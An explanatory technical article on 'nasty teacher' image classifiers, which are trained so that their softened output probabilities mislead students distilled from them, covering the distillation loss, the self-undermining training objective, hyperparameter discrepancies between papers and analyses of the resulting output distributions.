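# Nasty teachers: training a classifier whose output probabilities mislead models distilled from it

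## What is knowledge distillation, and why would a model's owner want to stop it?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small network that needs little computation but performs nearly as well as a large one. Because the method needs only the teacher's outputs, an outsider can also use it to copy a model whose workings the owner keeps secret. A nasty teacher is an image classifier designed to defend against this copying. It is roughly as accurate as an ordinary classifier, but its output probabilities are meant to lower the accuracy of any student that imitates them. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the idea and a way to train such a network.

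### From scores to probabilities

An image classifier takes in a picture and computes one raw score for each class on its list. These scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Distillation adds one ingredient, the temperature τ, which divides every logit beforehand:

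p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A larger τ shrinks the gaps between the logits, which makes the probabilities flatter.

This form of the method goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which describes the useful information in the probabilities that a network gives to wrong answers. A good classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Such ratios reflect how the network generalises. At the ordinary temperature, these probabilities are too close to zero to have much influence on a student's training, so distillation raises the temperature to make them large enough to use.

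Invented logits for a picture of a cat, in a classifier with only four classes, show the effect:

| Class | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 4 | τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 9 | 98.0% | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| dog | 5 | 1.8% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| deer | 3 | 0.24% | 13.3% | 23.4% |
| truck | −1 | 0.004% | 4.9% | 19.2% |

At temperature τ = 1, nearly all the probability is on "cat". At τ = 4, the probabilities also show that this cat looks a good deal like a dog, somewhat like a deer and not much like a truck. At τ = 20, the probabilities are nearly equal. Temperature never changes the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect which class ranks first or the classifier's accuracy. The softened teacher probabilities that a student trains on are called soft targets.

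Soft targets can carry a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on 60,000 handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had never trained on a 3, so it had learned about the digit from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

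Students may benefit from more than the information soft targets carry about similarity between classes. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) deliberately used a poor teacher, a network that had gone through its training data only once and classified 15.48% of test images correctly. A small student still gained 2.27 percentage points in accuracy from it. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft targets also work as regularisation, meaning that they keep a student from fitting its training examples too closely, and that this is at least as important as the similarity information. A poor teacher is therefore not necessarily harmful, and making students worse than they would have been with no teacher takes more than uninformative outputs.

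### What the student minimises

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a number called the loss. The student's loss has two parts, each based on a way of comparing probability distributions.

Cross-entropy compares a target distribution q with the network's output p:

H(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

For an ordinary label, q is one for the true class and zero for every other class, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. With natural logarithms, this is about 0.02 for the cat above. It would have been 0.69 if the network had assigned "cat" only 50%.

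Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. With t for the teacher's probabilities and s for the student's, it is

KL(t, s) = Σ_k t_k log(t_k / s_k)

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher's probabilities t and the student's probabilities s are equal, and it grows large when the student gives very little probability to a class to which the teacher gives a lot. Swapping t and s generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It equals the cross-entropy H(t, s) minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher. Since the teacher stays fixed while the student trains, lowering the KL divergence is equivalent to lowering the cross-entropy with the soft targets.

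If a student gives the cat picture the same logits as the teacher, but with "dog" and "truck" swapped, its cross-entropy with the label is still 0.02, the same as the teacher's, because this depends only on the probability of "cat". Its KL divergence from the teacher at τ = 4, however, is about 0.26. Soft targets specify how a network should distribute probability among the wrong classes, which labels don't. Nasty teacher training therefore can keep the correct class most probable while rearranging the probabilities of the others.

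The full loss for the student, in the form that Ma and colleagues use, is

loss = α τ_s² KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) cross-entropy(label, student)

The KL term compares teacher and student after dividing both sets of logits by τ_s, the student's temperature. (The subscript distinguishes it from τ_A, a temperature used in training a nasty teacher.) The cross-entropy term uses the student's ordinary probabilities, at a temperature of 1, as does the finished student when it runs. The distillation weight α sets how much of the loss comes from the teacher rather than the labels, from none at 0 to all at 1. Ma and colleagues set it to 0.9 by default, which fits what Hinton and colleagues found: students generally did best with a much lower weight on the labels.

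The factor τ_s² keeps the two terms in balance. Training adjusts the student using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. Without the factor, the gradient of the KL term at logit k is (s_k − t_k)/τ_s. The difference s_k − t_k also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ_s, because a high temperature flattens both distributions. The teacher's influence therefore falls as 1/τ_s², so at a temperature of 20 it would be about 400 times weaker than α suggests. Multiplying by τ_s² cancels this, which lets an experimenter try different temperatures without also changing the balance between teacher and labels. Hinton and colleagues also showed that at very high temperatures the KL term amounts to matching the teacher's logits, apart from a constant added to all of them.

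### Copying a model from its outputs

This loss uses nothing from the teacher except its outputs. A company may keep its classifier's parameters secret and offer the model as a "black box", such as an online service that takes a picture and returns class probabilities. It may do this because it spent a great deal on developing the model, or because the training data are private medical images. But anyone who can query the service can collect its outputs and distil from them. Returning probabilities instead of logits gives little protection, because the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant that doesn't affect softmax, so a copier can apply any temperature afterwards.

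An owner could make distillation harder by revealing less, but *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) considers two ways of doing this unsatisfactory. Returning scores for only the top few classes doesn't suit the many applications that need all of them, and adding random noise to the outputs would generally make the service worse for honest customers too.

How dangerous a copier is depends on what else the copier has.

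- **Training images and labels.** This copier can use the whole loss. Ma and colleagues have in mind a rival in an AI competition, where everyone trains on the same data and the prize is the few extra points that a leading model's outputs can add. Data can also get out by less regular routes. Jandial and colleagues mention leaks, and vendors who sell the same data twice.
- **Images only.** Without labels the cross-entropy term drops out and α is in effect 1. The copier sends pictures to the service and trains on whatever comes back. Hinton and colleagues had already noted that distillation can work entirely on unlabelled data.
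- **Neither.** In data-free distillation the copier manufactures the pictures. One such method, DAFL, trains a second network to generate images that draw strong responses from the teacher, and the student learns from those. With it, Ma and colleagues got a student to 92.49% accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test without any of the training images, when the ordinary teacher it copied scored 95.42%.

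*Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, by Kundu, Sun and colleagues, describes one intermediate case, in which the owner has unintentionally leaked part of the training set.

### What a nasty teacher is for

Ma and colleagues presented their defence at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. They wanted the network to classify nearly as well as a normally trained one, so that paying users lose little, while any student that learns by imitating it performs significantly worse. Their training method, self-undermining knowledge distillation, rewards the network both for correct labels and for softened probabilities that differ from those of a normal network.

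Earlier work on protecting models mostly used watermarks, hidden signatures that let an owner prove that a suspicious model derives from theirs. A watermark can help in a dispute, but only after the model has been copied. A nasty teacher is meant to make the copy perform too poorly to be useful.

It has more in common with a backdoor, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger, and then it fails. In both cases, a model that seems to work normally has a flaw built in during training. But a backdoor harms the model that contains it, and only when the trigger appears, whereas a nasty teacher keeps working and harms the students distilled from it, without needing a trigger in the input. Kundu and colleagues would have preferred the name "defensive teacher", because they see nothing nasty in an owner protecting private property,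 but they keep the established term.

### The test bed and the yardsticks

The experiments use three collections of small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes two of them, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, such as cat, dog, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. The third, Tiny-ImageNet, has 200 classes of 64×64 images, also with 500 training images per class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which provides a baseline for comparison when a student's accuracy collapses.

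The networks differ mainly in size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For CIFAR-100 versions, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, lists 1.3 million for ShuffleNetV2 and 2.4 million for MobileNetV2, two lightweight designs that usually serve as students. ResNet-18, with 11.2 million, serves as both teacher and student. ResNet-50 has 23.7 million, and Yuan and colleagues count about 34.5 million for ResNeXt-29, the largest teacher. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues also use a plain five-layer network and two cut-down ResNets, ResNetC-20 and ResNetC-32, as simpler students. In the data-free experiments, the teacher is a ResNet-34, which is nearly as large as ResNet-50.

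To say that a nasty teacher has harmed a student, one needs something to compare the student with. One yardstick is the student baseline, the accuracy that the same network reaches when it trains on labels alone. The other is the accuracy it reaches as the student of a normal teacher. Jandial and colleagues put both into formulas. Copying succeeds if

accuracy(student with teacher) > accuracy(student alone)

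and a method counts as a defence if

accuracy(student of protected teacher) < accuracy(student of unprotected teacher)

A defence can make distillation less effective and still leave the copier better off. On CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues' MobileNetV2 scored 69.12% when trained alone and 73.11% with a normal ResNet-18 as its teacher. If a protected teacher brought it to 71%, the protection would count as a defence, but the copier would still have gained almost two points. The copier would have done better without the teacher only if MobileNetV2 scored below 69.12%, and Ma and colleagues set out to meet this stricter standard.

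In their experiments, a student distilled from a normal teacher beats the same student trained on labels alone by at most about four points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and by about one point at best on CIFAR-10. The label-only baseline itself varies between laboratories by as much or more. MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet scores 51.72% in Ma and colleagues' experiments and 57.01% in Kundu and colleagues', so a student's result means little unless it is compared with a baseline from the same set of experiments. A copier who has no labels cannot train that baseline, so the student of a normal teacher is the more natural comparison for them.

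## How is a nasty teacher trained?

Ma and colleagues build a nasty teacher in two training runs. The first produces an ordinary classifier, which they freeze and use as a reference. In the second, a new network, the nasty teacher, learns to classify the same images correctly while moving its softened probabilities away from those of the reference. The owner releases the nasty teacher and must keep the reference private, since anyone who could query the reference could distil from it as usual.

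The name "self-undermining" fits because the reference network has the same architecture as the nasty teacher, so the teacher in effect trains against an ordinary version of itself. Training requires no data beyond the original training set.

### The objective

For a single training image, let z be the logits of the nasty network and a the logits of the reference, and let p and q be their softened probabilities at temperature τ_A. The nasty network then minimises

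loss = cross-entropy(label, softmax(z)) − ω τ_A² KL(p, q)

The cross-entropy term is the same as in normal training and uses probabilities at a temperature of 1. Because the KL term has a minus sign, the loss falls as the two softened distributions move apart. The undermining weight ω sets how much this separation affects the loss.

This loss differs from the student's loss in one flipped sign and in the order of the networks inside the KL divergence. The student's loss, as Ma and colleagues write it, puts the fixed network first and the network in training second, while this loss puts the network in training first. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order affects how the training behaves, especially how far it can go.

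### The procedure

1. **Train the reference.** This is normal training on labels. On CIFAR-10 it lasts 160 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of 10 after epochs 80 and 120. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet it lasts 200 epochs, and the learning rate drops by a factor of 5 after epochs 60, 120 and 160.
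2. **Freeze the reference.** Its parameters don't change again.
3. **Set up the nasty network.** It has the same architecture as the reference but its own parameters. The owner chooses τ_A and ω.
4. **Train the nasty network.** For each batch of images, compute the logits of both networks, work out the loss above, and adjust only the nasty network's parameters.
5. **Release the nasty network** at the end of the schedule.

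The software that Ma and colleagues released follows the same order. One script trains the normal network. The user then enters that network's architecture and the location of its saved parameters in a settings file, and a second script trains the nasty network.

Kundu and colleagues, who trained their own nasty teachers, used the same number of epochs and the same learning rates for the nasty network as for the reference. Training a nasty teacher therefore takes a little more than twice as much computation as training a normal one, because it requires two complete runs, plus computing the reference's logits for every batch in the second. Jandial and colleagues used batches of 128 images, or roughly 62,500 weight updates over a full run on CIFAR-10.

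Ma and colleagues set τ_A to 4 for CIFAR-10 and to 20 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They took these values from Yuan and colleagues' work on ordinary distillation, so the values were not chosen for nasty teachers.

### How the KL term moves each logit

The gradient of the KL term shows what the training does to the output for one image. Raising the logit z_k raises the softened probability p_k and lowers all the others, because they have to add up to one:

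∂p_k/∂z_k = p_k (1 − p_k) / τ_A

∂p_j/∂z_k = −p_j p_k / τ_A, for every other class j

Putting these into KL(p, q) = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j/q_j) and collecting terms gives

∂KL/∂z_k = (p_k / τ_A) [ln(p_k/q_k) − KL(p, q)]

Training moves each logit against the gradient of the loss. The loss contains the KL term multiplied by −ω τ_A², so the two minus signs cancel, and the KL term changes z_k in proportion to

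push on z_k = ω τ_A p_k [ln(p_k/q_k) − KL(p, q)]

The logarithm is positive if the nasty network gives class k more probability than the reference does, and negative if it gives less. KL(p, q) is the average of these logarithms, weighted by p. A class moves up if the nasty network already over-weights it enough for its logarithm to exceed this average, and otherwise it moves down. The training therefore widens existing differences, which makes false peaks grow.

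A second form of the same expression is easier to interpret. Write d_k = z_k − a_k for the distance between the two networks' logits for class k, and d̄ for the average of these distances weighted by p. Then

push on z_k = ω p_k (d_k − d̄)

This is exact. The further the logits have already moved from the reference, the harder they are pushed away from it. The pushes sum to zero across the classes, so one class's logit can rise only if others fall.

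*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2025) proves that, for networks with softmax outputs, the KL loss produces the same gradients as a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels, a decomposition that goes back to *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023). Only the squared error affects a nasty teacher, because the cross-entropy gives gradients only to the second distribution in the KL divergence, which comes from the frozen reference network. Nasty training reverses the sign of the KL term, so it maximises the squared error and pushes the teacher's logits away from the reference network's.

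The invented cat picture from earlier can serve as the reference. Suppose that partway through training, with τ_A = 4 and ω = 0.04, the nasty network has come to give "truck" somewhat more softened probability than the reference does, mostly at the expense of "dog":

| Class | Reference, q | Nasty network, p | Push from KL term | Push from label term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 59.8% | 60% | −0.0043 | +0.0077 |
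| dog | 22.0% | 15% | −0.0104 | −0.0039 |
| deer | 13.3% | 13% | −0.0015 | −0.0022 |
| truck | 4.9% | 12% | +0.0162 | −0.0016 |

The KL term raises the logit of "truck" and lowers all the others, including that of the correct answer, "cat". The label term raises the "cat" logit by more than the KL term lowers it. But it barely lowers the "truck" logit, because it uses a temperature of 1, where "truck" has a probability of only 0.16%. As the "truck" logit rises, that probability grows and the label term pushes the logit down more strongly, until the two terms balance. With a larger ω, they balance at a higher false peak.

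These are pushes on the logits for one image. A real network uses a single set of parameters for all images, so the change in any one output is a compromise among thousands of such pushes.

### Why the temperature has to be high

Because of the factor τ_A², temperature affects the second form of the push only through p_k. The factor has the same purpose as τ_s² in the student's loss. But p_k depends heavily on temperature. In the cat example, the reference gives "truck" over a thousand times as much probability at τ = 4 as at τ = 1. If the nasty network has similar logits, the KL term's push on "truck" grows by the same factor. At τ_A = 1, the KL term would barely push on the unlikely wrong classes.

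Because of the factor p_k, the KL term also stops acting on a wrong class once even its softened probability is close to zero, but it keeps pushing on classes that have risen. The nasty network should therefore end up with a few prominent classes and many negligible ones, and Ma and colleagues describe its outputs as "sparse multiple peaks". *Nasty Adversarial Training*, a paper from ICLR 2026, treats this sparsity as the main effect of the training and uses it to make classifiers more robust against images altered to fool them.

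### Where the nasty network starts

If the nasty network began as an exact copy of the reference, every distance d_k would be zero, and so would every push from the KL term, because KL divergence is at its minimum when two distributions are equal and its slope there is zero. The label term would still change the copy's parameters slightly from batch to batch, and because the KL push is proportional to the existing distance, small differences would grow into large ones. But training would depend on chance differences to start separating the two networks.

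Ma and colleagues say that the two networks have different parameters, but they don't give the nasty network's starting values. It seems to start from ordinary random values, because they train it for the full number of epochs, starting at the same high learning rate they use to train a network from scratch.

With a random start, the KL term acts from the first batch. An untrained network gives all classes about the same logit, so d_k is lowest for the classes to which the reference gives the most probability and highest for those to which it gives the least. For the cat picture, the KL term would at first lower "cat", lower "dog" to a lesser extent, and raise "truck". The label term is much stronger at this stage and soon brings "cat" to the top, but among the wrong classes, the early pushes favour those that least resemble the true class. It is harder to predict how much of this effect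 remains in the finished network, since all images share the same parameters and the balance between classes shifts during training.

### How far apart the two networks can get

The KL term rewards distance, so one might worry that the training never settles, with the network chasing an ever larger reward at the expense of its accuracy. In the order that Ma and colleagues print, the reward has a ceiling. Splitting the logarithm gives

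KL(p, q) = Σ_k p_k ln(1/q_k) − H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k is the entropy of p, which is never negative. The sum is an average of the values ln(1/q_k), weighted by p, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Therefore

KL(p, q) ≤ max_k ln(1/q_k)

The reference is frozen, so this ceiling is a fixed number for each image. For the cat picture at τ = 4 it is ln(1/0.049), or about 3.0. The nasty network could reach it only by putting all its probability on "truck", the class with the lowest probability under the reference, and the label term prevents that. At very high temperatures q becomes nearly uniform, and the ceiling approaches the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10, 4.6 for CIFAR-100 and 5.3 for Tiny-ImageNet.

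Swapping the two distributions removes the ceiling. The divergence becomes

KL(q, p) = Σ_k q_k ln(q_k/p_k)

and this grows without limit as any p_k approaches zero. A network could earn as much reward as it liked by driving the logit of a single wrong class towards minus infinity, and its label loss would not suffer, because removing probability from a wrong class never hurts the right one. The push on each logit would be ω τ_A (p_k − q_k). For a class that the nasty network has already eliminated, this is still about −ω τ_A q_k, so the logit would go on falling until training stopped or some other restraint held it. One such restraint is weight decay, a gentle pull on all parameters towards zero, which Ma and colleagues use throughout.

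In either order, the KL term does not change a network that copies the reference exactly, but it magnifies any differences that exist. When a class has lost nearly all its probability, the swapped order lowers that probability further, while the printed order leaves it almost unchanged.

It is unclear from later papers which order people use in practice. Kundu and colleagues and Jandial and colleagues both write the nasty network first, as in the original formula. But they also write the student first in the ordinary distillation loss, where the teacher usually comes first, so they may not have meant the order to matter.

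The same uncertainty affects the one direct measurement of the distance. Jandial and colleagues found a KL divergence between nasty and normal teachers of 0.44 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was 14.6 for a ResNet-18 and 10.5 for a ResNet-50. They don't state the temperature or the direction. The ceiling is at most the logarithm of the number of classes plus the gap between the reference's highest and lowest logits divided by the temperature. At τ = 20, an average of 14.6 would need images with a gap of at least 200, compared with 10 in the cat example. More likely, the researchers measured at a lower temperature, took the divergence in the other direction or rescaled the result. The figures confirm that nasty training separates the networks, but they can't be used to judge how close the divergence comes to the ceiling.

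### Does it matter which network serves as the reference?

Nothing in the objective requires the reference to have the same architecture as the nasty teacher. Ma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a nasty ResNet-18 against three different references: another ResNet-18, the plain five-layer CNN and a ResNeXt-29. They then distilled four students from each of the resulting teachers. The table gives the nasty teacher's accuracy and, for each student, the change from the accuracy it reaches on labels alone:

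| Reference | Nasty teacher | CNN student | ResNetC-20 student | ResNetC-32 student | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | −4.18 | −4.27 | −3.35 | −1.72 |
| Plain CNN | 93.82% | −9.52 | −3.96 | −2.64 | −1.08 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 94.55% | −3.89 | −4.11 | −3.56 | −1.38 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a weak reference such as the CNN may produce a less effective nasty teacher, and that stronger references produce more effective ones, though the gains soon level off. They consider a reference with the same architecture as the nasty teacher a convenient default.

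Their results only partly support this. With the CNN as reference, three of the four students lost 0.31 to 0.71 points less than with a ResNet-18 reference. But the CNN student lost 9.52 points instead of 4.18, by far the largest difference in the table. Averaged over the four students, the CNN reference did the most damage. It also reduced the nasty teacher's own performance the most, to 1.31 points below a normal ResNet-18, compared with 0.57 points below when the reference was a ResNet-18.

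The student whose performance fell so sharply may have done so because it has the same architecture as the reference. A plain CNN trained on its own would probably distribute its probabilities much as the reference CNN does, and the nasty teacher was trained specifically to avoid that distribution. If this is right, an owner who could guess the copier's architecture might benefit from using it for the reference. However, the idea rests on one result, and the ResNet-18 column supports it only weakly. The ResNet-18 student lost most with a ResNet-18 reference, but only a third of a point more than with a ResNeXt-29 reference.

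The experiment hardly tests stronger references. ResNeXt-29 is only slightly better than ResNet-18 when both are trained normally on CIFAR-10 (95.60% against 95.13%), and it did more harm than ResNet-18 to just one of the four students. The table also doesn't show how much each figure would vary if the training were repeated. When Kundu and colleagues distilled students from nasty teachers on CIFAR-10 with two different random seeds, the standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.18 points. The smallest differences in the table fall within that range, and two seeds may not capture the variation that comes from training a new nasty teacher. The five-point difference for the CNN student is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

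### How strongly to weight the divergence

The weight ω is the owner's main control. Ma and colleagues tried values from 0 up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. At ω = 0 the KL term vanishes and the network is a normal classifier. As ω increased, both the students and the nasty teacher lost more accuracy, so an owner can trade some accuracy for stronger protection. Students of the nasty teachers did worse at every weight tried, so the method doesn't depend on finding one particular value. These results would be expected from the gradient, because the KL term's contribution to it is proportional to ω, while the label term that protects accuracy stays the same.

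A less accurate nasty teacher does not necessarily do more harm to its students. Jandial and colleagues stopped training a nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 early, at 93.02% accuracy, whereas the full schedule reached 94.28%. A ShuffleNetV2 student scored 87.81% with the early-stopped teacher and 79.73% with the fully trained one. A plain CNN student scored 84.62% and 82.27%, respectively. Only MobileNetV2 did worse with the early-stopped teacher, at 28.58% instead of 31.73%. On CIFAR-100, stopping a ResNet-50 early changed the students' results by less than a percentage point. An owner who stops training early may therefore lose accuracy and get weaker protection.

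Sources differ on the value of ω that produced the published CIFAR-10 results. Ma and colleagues give 0.004. Kundu and colleagues use 0.04 and cite the original paper for it. Jandial and colleagues also use 0.04 and say they follow the configurations in the released code. All three groups give 0.005 for CIFAR-100.

The original paper's ω = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 is most likely a misprint for 0.04. Using 0.04, Jandial and colleagues nearly matched the original result, with a plain CNN student that scored 82.27%, compared with 82.46% in the original. The nasty ResNet-18 teachers also scored similarly, at 94.28% for Jandial and colleagues, 94.67% for Kundu and colleagues and 94.56% in the original. Given how the results change with ω, a tenfold difference should have produced a larger gap. The ranges tested in the original paper also suggest 0.04. For CIFAR-100, the range was 0 to 0.01, and the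 chosen value, 0.005, is exactly in the middle. For CIFAR-10, it was 0 to 0.1, so 0.04 would be near the middle and 0.004 almost at the bottom. Ma and colleagues also give ω = 0.04, with τ_A = 4, as the setting for their data-free experiments.

The difference would matter to anyone who trained a nasty teacher using the printed value. In the cat example, reducing ω from 0.04 to 0.004 cuts the KL term's upward push on "truck" from 0.0162 to 0.0016, which the label term's downward push cancels. The false peak would stop growing at that point, whereas with the larger weight it would grow much further.

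The discrepancy is smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, where Ma and colleagues and Jandial and colleagues give the KL term a weight of 0.01 and Kundu and colleagues use 0.005, although they too cite the original paper for their settings. A nasty ResNet-18 scored 0.96 points less than a normal one in the original experiment and 0.99 points less in Kundu and colleagues' version. Despite these similar drops, differences between the two groups' students on this dataset may partly reflect a milder nasty teacher, because Kundu and colleagues gave the KL term only half the weight.

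## What do a nasty teacher's outputs look like, and how does its accuracy survive?

Three research groups have plotted the class probabilities of a nasty teacher next to those of a normally trained network. In all of their plots, the normal network has one high peak, at the correct class, and the nasty teacher has several. Ma and colleagues plotted a ResNet-18 and Kundu and colleagues a ResNet-50, both on CIFAR-10. In the plots by Jandial and colleagues, a few wrong classes score almost as high as the correct one, while the other wrong classes score almost zero.

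The nasty teacher's accuracy stays close to normal despite these distorted outputs. In Ma and colleagues' seven comparisons on the three datasets, it was 0.02 to 2.60 percentage points lower than a normal teacher's. Kundu and colleagues' nasty ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had exactly the same accuracy as their normal one.

### False peaks and suppressed classes

A normal network's softened probabilities reflect which classes resemble each other, but a nasty teacher's extra peaks need not. Ma and colleagues give the example of "bird" and "dog" both getting high values for the same picture. These values imply that birds and dogs look more alike than they do, which Ma and colleagues call a "false sense of generalization". They write only that the peaks "might be" unrelated to how the network generalises, and they don't count how often a peak falls on a class that looks nothing like the true one.

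Classes with near-zero probability can also mislead the student. If a nasty teacher assigns almost no probability to "dog" for a picture of a cat, its output omits the resemblance between cats and dogs that a normal teacher would convey. The KL term in nasty training causes both these suppressed classes and the false peaks, because it raises classes that already have too much probability at the expense of the rest.

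A teacher can suppress classes without creating false peaks. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, took a normally trained network, kept the logits of its few highest-scoring classes and set all the others to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities exactly zero. The classes that this "stingy teacher" keeps are not misleading, because the normal network ranks them highest. Ma, Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that it harms students more than a nasty teacher does, and they argue that suppression is the key to the nasty teacher's effect. If they are right, a teacher can harm students without any misleading similarity, though false peaks may still add to the harm from a nasty teacher.

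The network can still hold information about classes whose probabilities are close to zero. The logits of these suppressed classes are very low but not all equal, and a high enough temperature reveals the differences. When Jandial and colleagues raised the temperature from 4 to 50, they could see variation among the low-scoring classes that had been invisible at 4.

### How the correct class stays on top

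An invented example with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 shows how a network can have large false peaks and still classify well. Suppose a normal network, given a picture of a cat, assigns a logit of 12 to "cat", 6 to "dog" and 0 to every other class. A nasty network also assigns 12 to "cat", but it assigns 8 each to "truck" and "frog", and −8 to every other class, including "dog".

| Class | Normal logit | Nasty logit | Normal, τ = 1 | Nasty, τ = 1 | Normal, τ = 4 | Nasty, τ = 4 |
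|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 12 | 12 | 99.7% | 96.5% | 61.7% | 56.1% |
| dog | 6 | −8 | 0.25% | near 0 | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| truck | 0 | 8 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| frog | 0 | 8 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| each of the other six | 0 | −8 | 0.0006% | near 0 | 3.1% | 0.4% |

At τ = 1, the nasty network's output looks unremarkable, with 96.5% on "cat" and less than 2% each on "truck" and "frog". At τ = 4, the value of τ_A for CIFAR-10, "truck" and "frog" each have more than a third as much probability as "cat", and the output barely shows the image's real resemblance to "dog".

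The first part of the training loss, the cross-entropy with the label at τ = 1, is 0.003 for the normal network and 0.036 for the nasty one, so the distortion adds 0.033 to the loss. The second part uses the KL divergence of the nasty output from the normal one at τ = 4, which is about 0.67. Multiplying it by τ_A² = 16 and by ω = 0.04 gives a reward of 0.43, about 13 times the increase in cross-entropy. With ω = 0.004, the value printed in the original paper for CIFAR-10, the reward would be 0.043, about 1.3 times the increase.

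Suppose the suppressed classes stayed 20 logits below "cat". The KL term and the label term would then balance with the false peaks about 3 logits below "cat" at ω = 0.04, and about 6 below at ω = 0.004.

The example works because temperature shrinks the gaps between logits. If a false peak's logit is g below that of the correct class, its probability is e^(−g/τ) times as large. With two such peaks, and all other classes negligible, the cross-entropy with the label is ln(1 + 2e^(−g)). The next table compares this loss with the height of each false peak, as a share of the correct class's softened probability:

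| Gap g | Label loss | Height at τ = 4 | Height at τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.240 | 61% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.036 | 37% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.005 | 22% | 74% |
| 8 | 0.0007 | 14% | 67% |

Widening the gap from 4 to 8 makes the label loss more than 50 times smaller. At τ = 20, the setting for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the same change lowers the false peak only from 82% to 67% of the correct class's probability. The network can therefore have both a low label loss and high false peaks after softening.

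Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest logit, so these gaps don't cause errors by themselves. But a false peak leaves less room for error on a difficult picture. Suppose bad lighting lowers the "cat" logit from 12 to 7 and leaves the others unchanged. The normal network would still predict "cat", since "dog" is at 6. The nasty network would predict "truck" or "frog", which are at 8. These narrower margins may explain the nasty teacher's small losses in accuracy. Testing this would require checking whether a false peak has a higher logit than the correct class in the pictures that only the nasty teacher misclassifies.

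Suppressing a class takes a much wider logit gap than creating a false peak, especially at a high temperature. For a wrong class to have a hundredth of the correct class's softened probability, its logit has to be about 18 lower at τ = 4 and about 92 lower at τ = 20. The plots in Ma et al. and Kundu et al. are from CIFAR-10, where τ_A is 4, so outputs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, where τ_A is 20, may not look as sparse.

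The order of the two networks in the KL divergence also affects which kind of distortion the training rewards. In the order Ma and colleagues print, with the nasty network first, "truck" and "frog" together add 0.79 to the divergence in the cat example, and the other classes reduce it by 0.11. With the normal network first, "dog" and the six other suppressed classes add 0.88 and the false peaks reduce the total, which comes to 0.82. Teams that order the networks differently might therefore get nasty teachers with different-looking outputs.

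### Does nasty training mainly change the last layer?

The layers of a ResNet-18 before the last one turn a picture into 512 numbers, called its features. The last layer is fully connected, so it computes each logit as a weighted sum of all the features, plus a constant. Ma and colleagues compared the features and logits of the normal and nasty networks using t-SNE, a technique that van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008 for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

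For each data point, t-SNE uses distances in the original space to calculate how likely every other point is to be its neighbour. It then places all the points on a plane and moves them to make the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible, again using a KL divergence to measure the mismatch. Points that start out close together mostly stay together, so groups of similar pictures appear as clusters. The distances between clusters and their positions on the page are much less reliable.

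In Ma and colleagues' plots of the features, the nasty network separates the ten classes about as well as the normal one. Jandial and colleagues found the same when they plotted their own networks' features. The two networks differ much more in the plots of the logits, where the nasty network's clusters are heavily shifted. Kundu and colleagues also found shifted clusters in the logits of their nasty ResNet-50, and some classes moved closer together, although t-SNE plots don't reliably show distances between clusters.

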